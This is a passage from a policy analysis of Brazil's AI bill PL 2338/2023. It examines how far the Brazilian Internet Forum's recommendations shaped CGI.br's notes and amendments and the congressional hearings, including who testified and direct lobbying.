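They wanted separate requirements for fields such as health and credit, which makes sense because people need different things from a review. A person who was denied a loan may only need to correct a record of a debt they have already paid, and can usually wait a few days. If triage software puts a patient at the back of the queue, the patient needs a clinician to review the case immediately.

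This is one of the few points on which the two camps of 2023 could agree. Direitos na Rede would get a general right that people can enforce, and the business coalition would get rules written by regulators who know the industry. The Senate's text divides the work in much the same way. Regulators could also start before Congress votes, at least on fully automated decisions that use personal data, because the LGPD already covers them.

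#### Sandboxes and the ANPD's growing role

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Brazil's central bank and securities regulator have used sandboxes for financial firms. Under the AI theme, sandboxes are meant to reduce the gap between what companies and regulators know about the companies' systems. Under the theme on children, they are a place for companies to discuss safety and their duty to prevent harm. The Recado does not specify which rules a regulator could relax, which is the most important detail for a product aimed at children.

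The same AI theme mentions the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. Sandboxes could add to this risk because the regulator learns about the technology from the firms in the trial, and large firms can spare more staff to take part. Publishing the results and letting outside researchers examine them would help, but the Recado doesn't include either condition in its proposal.

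All this would mean more work for the ANPD, which had already gained duties under the ECA Digital and the two decrees. On 6 June, just after the forum, the law professor Carlos Affonso de Souza argued in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo that the decrees had improperly expanded the agency's powers.

Rená replied in his column three days later that the nickname was accurate and that Brazil needed such an agency. He thought Congress had deliberately failed to act and that making the ANPD the referee was the best option for now. He conceded that the decrees had serious flaws, including too little open consultation and some points that seemed to have been added at the last minute.

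Rená has a point about the delay. On the day his column appeared, the Chamber's president ruled out a vote on the AI bill that week. But the decree he proposes is a fragile solution, because a later president of Brazil can revoke it without asking Congress. The flaws he concedes are also hard to reconcile with the forum's principles. The Recado calls the participation of young people, creators and civil society a condition for legitimate governance, and a government that adds provisions at the last minute gives them no chance to respond.

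### How far the Recado can be trusted

CGI.br names no speakers in the Recado and does not attribute any recommendation to a sector or a session. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the request that Congress advance PL 2338/2023 came from a deputy, a software company or a group of illustrators, or how many of the 30 sessions backed it. The proposal for collective payment appears under two themes, but both mentions could come from a single workshop.

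Under CGI.br's submission guide, the organisers' contact who fills in the proposal form is also responsible for sending in the report, so one person may handle both the question put to the panel and the account of the answers. CGI.br, which merges the reports, had already described rules for AI as pressing in its *Nota Pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação da Inteligência* (2026), adopted in January. There is no sign that this affected the summary, but the Recado's call for urgency is not an independent endorsement of CGI.br's position.

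The Recado leaves out most of the disagreement. It gives no example of a panellist who opposed the bill or one of the recommendations, although the workshop rules require a speaker from business on every panel. Some tension is still visible between the themes. Under cybersecurity, the Recado says courts should apply the law rigorously to platforms that fail to act. Under AI and regulation, it reports panellists' worries that platforms would wrongly remove posts by vulnerable groups, journalists and small entrepreneurs. Both concerns are reasonable, but a platform that faces heavier penalties for leaving a post up has more reason to delete it when in doubt. Lawmakers would have to decide whether it is worse to remove posts wrongly or to leave up posts that should be removed.

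A similar dispute may lie behind the request to base health rules on "real risks". A company could use the phrase to oppose obligations for harms that nobody has yet documented, while a patients' group could use it to demand stricter rules for software that has already treated some people unfairly. The same theme also covers algorithmic bias and the exclusion of Indigenous peoples from digital health, but it is unclear from the Recado which meaning the panel intended.

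Panellists discussed the hidden human labour behind AI, the insecure conditions of platform workers and the extraction of data from people's work, but the report contains no recommendation on labour. The panel may have been unable to agree on one, or it may have been lost when CGI.br shortened the reports.

Rená gives a livelier picture of the forum. He compares it to tecnobrega, a dance music from Pará that mixes Caribbean guitars, Amazonian percussion and electronic keyboards, played on enormous sound systems. He says the music amplifies the tension between its influences and still gets people to dance together. This is one enthusiastic participant's impression, and he does not show that the arguments in Belém led to any coordination. But he does treat conflict as part of the forum's purpose, and the Recado records very little of it. The panel recordings are a better source for those disagreements.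 Manual do Usuário's *Brazilian Internet Forum (FIB16) in Belém, Pará*, a photo report by a technology blog, notes that all the panels were streamed and are on YouTube.

The largest gap in the Recado is police use of facial recognition in public places, which was civil society's main objection to the bill in 2023. Yet less than three weeks after the forum closed, the Chamber had PL 1828/2023 on its agenda for 17 June, a bill to authorise facial recognition cameras in stations, trains, buses, streets and public offices across the country. Data Privacy Brasil called for the bill to be withdrawn from the agenda immediately, warning that it would turn Brazil into a state of facial surveillance.

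## What the forum changed in CGI.br's positions and in Congress

A recommendation from the forum could reach the bill if CGI.br adopted it and then persuaded Congress. Speakers at the forum could also testify at a hearing themselves. CGI.br's notes can't have shaped the Senate's text, because it published its first note on the bill in November 2025, eleven months after the Senate vote.

### How CGI.br reached its positions

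CGI.br was already following the bill in July 2024, two months after the Curitiba forum. Its briefing from that month covered the main disputes, including the absence of credit scoring from the high-risk list and the exceptions that would let police use facial recognition. The briefing credited civil society with the warning about credit scoring and did not mention the forum.

CGI.br members discussed a draft public note in September 2025 and planned to finish it by email, but did not, according to the *Ata da Reunião de 14 de novembro de 2025* (2025). In November the adviser Ramon Costa presented a deliberately short version, based on what CGI.br's working group on AI had agreed. Alexandre Freire, who represented the telecoms regulator Anatel, feared that such a detailed bill would drive away investment and asked whether the note could mention this. Mielli replied that the government saw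 nothing in the bill that would prevent innovation.

CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025), adopted that day, backed the bill as a starting point and the ANPD as coordinator. It called for keeping and strengthening the risk categories, with proportionate duties for small developers, and raised the environmental risks of data centres. It praised the hearings and seminars in Congress for bringing in different sectors, but again did not mention the forum.

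The next text was more specific. At the January 2026 meeting, the third-sector member Bia Barbosa asked who had written it. According to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de janeiro de 2026* (2026), the advisory staff had written it from outlines by the AI working group. The group had met only a few times.

Costa and his colleague Juliana Oms wanted to move quickly because they expected a vote in February. Henrique Faulhaber, a business member, objected that the working group had not discussed the subject properly and that nobody had seen the rapporteur's text. Demi Getschko, who had signed the business coalition's letter in 2023, also warned against rushing into technical detail. Mielli answered that the full committee had been discussing the bill for a year and that the proposals were limited adjustments.

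Before members turned to the draft, they heard two outside experts: Bruno Bioni, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, and Laura Schertel Mendes, of the teaching and research institute IDP, who had sat on the commission of jurists that prepared the original bill. Mendes suggested asking the rapporteur to publish his text early enough for a proper debate. Barbosa made a similar proposal later in the meeting, and CGI.br put the request to the Chamber in a public note dated the same day. CGI.br thus adopted an outsider's suggestion, but Mendes made it at a committee meeting, not at the forum. Both experts supported the bill, and CGI.br invited no outside critic to speak on it that day.

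Members also agreed on two technical notes, but Mielli held back the one on PL 2338/2023 because members still disagreed about it. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 27 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026) shows how they settled their disagreements. Faulhaber wanted Article 13 to ban only the "operational use" of prohibited systems, so that companies could still develop them. Bianca Kremer, a third-sector member, replied that the bill did not define the term and that courts could read it broadly or narrowly. Barbosa said opponents of regulation were using the same tactic in Congress. Faulhaber gave way and also dropped his proposal to keep the exceptions for facial recognition.

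The minutes of neither meeting record anyone citing a forum session during the debate on the bill. A session may still have influenced the debate, but CGI.br does record such links in other cases. For its contribution on age checks online, it held two workshops in October 2025 with regulators, civil society groups and platforms. An adviser then told the committee what each side had said and that the workshops had directly informed the draft.

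CGI.br (2026) mentions the forum in its technical note on the executive's companion bill, PL 6237/2025. It asks for a seat on CRIA, a planned advisory council of civil society, business and people affected by AI, and cites the forum as an example of its ability to bring people together. It does not credit the forum with any of its positions on AI, though it does claim influence for another of its events, saying that its privacy seminar hosted the first discussions of the LGPD.

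There is better evidence that CGI.br influenced the forum. At the February meeting, members discussed the main sessions for the forum in Belém. The staff had proposed four subjects linked to CGI.br's current work, including AI regulation and copyright. When a later forum agrees with CGI.br, this may be partly because CGI.br chose the questions.

### What the March 2026 note would change

CGI.br issued its technical note on PL 2338/2023 in March 2026, two months before the Belém forum, so only earlier editions could have influenced it. The note contains proposed wording for several of the bill's articles.

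Article 12 of the Senate's text says that a developer or operator *may* assess a system's risk before putting it on the market. CGI.br would change this to *must*. The rest of the law depends on a system's risk level, so it works poorly if companies can skip the assessment. Regulators could allow a simpler assessment in some cases, which CGI.br intends for small firms and low-impact systems.

This would restore an earlier rule. The assessment was compulsory in the draft that CGI.br's staff described in July 2024. Amendment 135 would have deleted it, according to a Senado Federal report on the amendments. Even with the change, companies would classify their own systems, so a regulator would still have to check the doubtful cases.

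**Article 13: facial recognition.** The Senate's text bans real-time biometric identification at a distance in public places, but with four sets of exceptions:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's authorisation;
- searches for victims and missing people, or serious threats to life;
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison;
- recapturing fugitives and carrying out court orders.

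CGI.br would delete all four. Its main argument is that police cannot look for one suspect without scanning everyone who passes, and that the system must already be running to catch a crime in progress. CGI.br cites a count of 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian public security, which could cover about 87 million people. In Buenos Aires, a system meant to find some 40,000 fugitives was used to obtain personal information on about 10 million people.

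The proposal would still let regulators create new exceptions for policing and missing people after public consultation, but only under a separate law with safeguards such as human review. A permissive Congress could bring back much of what CGI.br wants to remove. Until Congress passed such a law, police could not use live recognition even to look for a missing child, which is probably the hardest consequence to defend.

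Article 13 of the bill bans systems intended to help produce sexual abuse material involving children, but has no equivalent for adults. CGI.br proposes also banning systems intended to create or spread nude or sexual images of people without their express consent. It points out that women are the targets of more than 90 per cent of sexual deepfakes.

A ban based on purpose would not cover a general chatbot that people misuse. CGI.br cites Grok, the social network X's AI system, which generated abusive images on a large scale although its developer had not designed it for that. Under another proposed clause, authorities could ban a system if its developer repeatedly failed to prevent prohibited uses, but they would first have to prove this in a formal proceeding. Many people could be harmed before it ended.

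Articles 13 and 14 of the Senate's text contradict each other on predicting crime. Article 13 bans systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate their risk of committing a crime, but Article 14 lists the prediction of offences from personal profiles as high risk, which would make it legal. CGI.br would delete that part of Article 14 and keep the ban. Neither passage covers software that predicts where crimes will happen without profiling anyone.

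CGI.br would also add credit scoring to the high-risk list, so that people could ask for an explanation of their score.

Article 77 leaves the moderation and recommendation of online content to a separate law. CGI.br would delete the article so that AI regulators could act when moderation and recommendation systems harm freedom of expression. Faulhaber had preferred to keep it and deal with the subject in a law on platforms. Barbosa told members that the third sector was asking the rapporteur to go further and classify these systems as high risk. She considered deletion a middle position.

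### Do the texts match the forum's recommendations?

The five points IRIS published after the Uberlândia workshop are the most useful basis for comparison. For Curitiba and Salvador, the table uses the issues the organisers raised, which is a weaker test.

| Forum point | Senate text | March 2026 note |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation can support innovation (2023) | Present: support for Brazilian AI, lighter rules for small firms | Present |
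| Marginalised groups help make AI and its rules (2023) | Partly: non-discrimination, seats on an advisory council | Partly: public consultation, but no role in design |
| Several disciplines and sectors shape the rules (2023) | Present: sector regulators and two advisory bodies | Present |
| The law fits Brazilian conditions (2023) | Partly: incentives for national technology | Partly: Brazilian evidence on policing and credit, nothing on connectivity |
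| Impact assessments, audits and transparency reports (2023) | Partly: impact assessments, but optional risk assessment | Partly: compulsory risk assessment, no general audit duty |
| Limits on using public personal data to train AI (2024) | Partly: general right to data protection | Absent |
| Disclosure of AI's environmental impact (2025) | Partly: environmental protection as a principle | Absent |

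Most of the matches are too general to show influence. The jurists had chosen a law based on risk and individual rights before the Uberlândia forum, and both CGI.br and IRIS could have taken these ideas from their bill. The Senate had finished its text before the Salvador workshop.

The March note's most specific proposals are not among the five IRIS points. The footnotes are a better guide to their sources. On facial recognition, CGI.br cites the 2023 note that LAPIN wrote for Direitos na Rede. On credit scoring, it cites a chapter by Kremer in a book edited by Oms, so a committee member and one of the advisers who presented the draft already knew the subject well.

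The environmental issue is the closest thing to a test of whether the forum influenced CGI.br. CGI.br mentioned data centres in its November note, six months after the Salvador workshop. But it could also have picked up the issue from LAPIN, which had proposed disclosure in 2023, or from witnesses who discussed data centres in the Chamber in August 2025. By March, CGI.br's proposals no longer included the subject.

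### Who spoke in the Senate

Two moderators from the Uberlândia forum, Fernanda Rodrigues of IRIS and Cynthia Picolo of LAPIN, testified at the same Senate hearing on 26 October 2023, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023). The committee invited ten people and gave each up to ten minutes. Senator Eduardo Gomes, who later rewrote the bill, requested and opened the hearing.

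Rodrigues could therefore have taken the workshop's points directly to the rapporteur, two months before IRIS published them. The Senate also moved towards LAPIN's position on one issue by banning software that estimates a person's risk of offending, in Article 13 of the approved text. But that ban isn't among the points from the IRIS workshop, and other civil society groups were also campaigning against police AI.

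Ana Luíza Gomes's master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, *A construção da governança algorítmica no Brasil* (2026), covers all 14 of the Senate committee's public hearings. Gomes used software to group the vocabulary of the transcripts, which total about 1.4 million characters, into five classes. The two largest were "global context and innovation" (35.5 per cent) and "governance and risks" (33.1 per cent). The analysis does not show whose arguments persuaded the senators.

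Gomes counted 104 participants in the hearings, 89 of them outside guests. Only about five (4.8 per cent) spoke for Indigenous people, Black people, workers or artists, and 26.9 per cent were women. She concludes that experts dominated the hearings and that this weakened their democratic legitimacy. On this evidence, the Senate did not give marginalised groups the leading part in the debate that the Uberlândia panel had wanted for them.

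### Who spoke in the Chamber

In *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, a study for Data Privacy Brasil, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) analysed the Chamber's 12 hearings. They followed the sessions, checked their notes against official records and sorted the speakers into four sectors. They left the first hearing out of the count because deputies used it to plan their work.

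Business had the largest average share of speakers at each hearing, with 33.1 per cent, followed by government with 27.7 per cent, civil society with 21.6 per cent and the scientific community with 15 per cent. The study's tables instead give 17.6 per cent for the scientific community, which brings the total from 97.4 to 100 per cent.

The study's sector labels matter more than this slip. One table counts Marcos Ferrari of Conexis Brasil, which represents telecoms companies, as civil society, but the list of participants puts him under business. The study also counts Instituto Millenium as civil society, although it signed the business coalition's letter in 2023. Moving both to business would raise that sector's share to about 36 per cent and reduce civil society's to about 19 per cent. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that some organisations are hard to classify.

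They also looked for ideas that the Senate had not explored in depth. These included state-level digital sovereignty (illustrated by Piauí's own AI programme), shared computing infrastructure for start-ups, and bioethics committees for digital health. Shared infrastructure would address a weakness that the IRIS panel had identified in 2023, but the study doesn't trace any of these ideas to the forum.

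The study's list of witnesses includes three CGI.br members but none of the speakers or organisers from the two Uberlândia workshops. Cristiane Rauen spoke for the development and industry ministry, Freire for Anatel and Ferrari for Conexis Brasil. Nobody on the list spoke for CGI.br, and Freire had doubts about the bill that CGI.br as a whole did not share, so these appearances are poor evidence of the committee's influence.

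Testimony at a hearing had a clear way to reach the deputies because the Chamber's legislative consultants wrote summaries for the special committee. For example, Carneiro and Fernandes's summary in *Informação Técnica* covers the hearing where Freire and Ferrari spoke. Forum speakers had to rely on deputies or their staff watching a panel or reading the Recado.

### Shared people and direct lobbying

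The case for indirect influence rests mainly on people who moved between these settings. CGI.br's January minutes list a technical adviser named Clarissa Mendes Gonçalves, who has the same full name as IP.rec's panellist in Uberlândia and is presumably the same person. Mielli welcomed new advisory staff at that meeting, so Gonçalves may have arrived too late to work on the draft, which Costa and Oms presented. Mielli, Faulhaber and two other members also sit on the commission that plans the forum. They could have heard an argument on a panel and used it months later without mentioning where it came from.

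Panels also let people try out arguments. A speaker who has answered a sceptical company lawyer in front of an audience will probably do better before a senator. Minutes and footnotes would rarely show this effect, so the lack of evidence in them is a stronger reason to doubt a large direct influence than a small indirect one.

But the organisations involved could reach Congress without the forum. Bioni and Mendes testified in the Chamber on 10 June 2025, seven months before they advised CGI.br. In July, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) made their case publicly in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, and Almeida testified in September. Data Privacy Brasil also sent the deputies its proposals in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). Pablo Nunes, whose research on facial recognition CGI.br cites in its March note,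 took part in the last hearing.

Businesses had the same access. The National Confederation of Industry and several of the largest technology companies sent witnesses to the Chamber. Brasil de Fato blamed the confederation's lobbying for the delay in the Senate. CGI.br uses a government relations firm, Foco, whose representative briefs CGI.br's members on bills in Congress.

Direct lobbying explains the record better than the forum does, because the organisations' papers and testimony contain the specific demands that later appeared in the Senate's text or in CGI.br's note. The forum may have helped some organisations refine their arguments or meet allies. It won't be clear whether CGI.br's own amendments have any effect until Ribeiro publishes his report.
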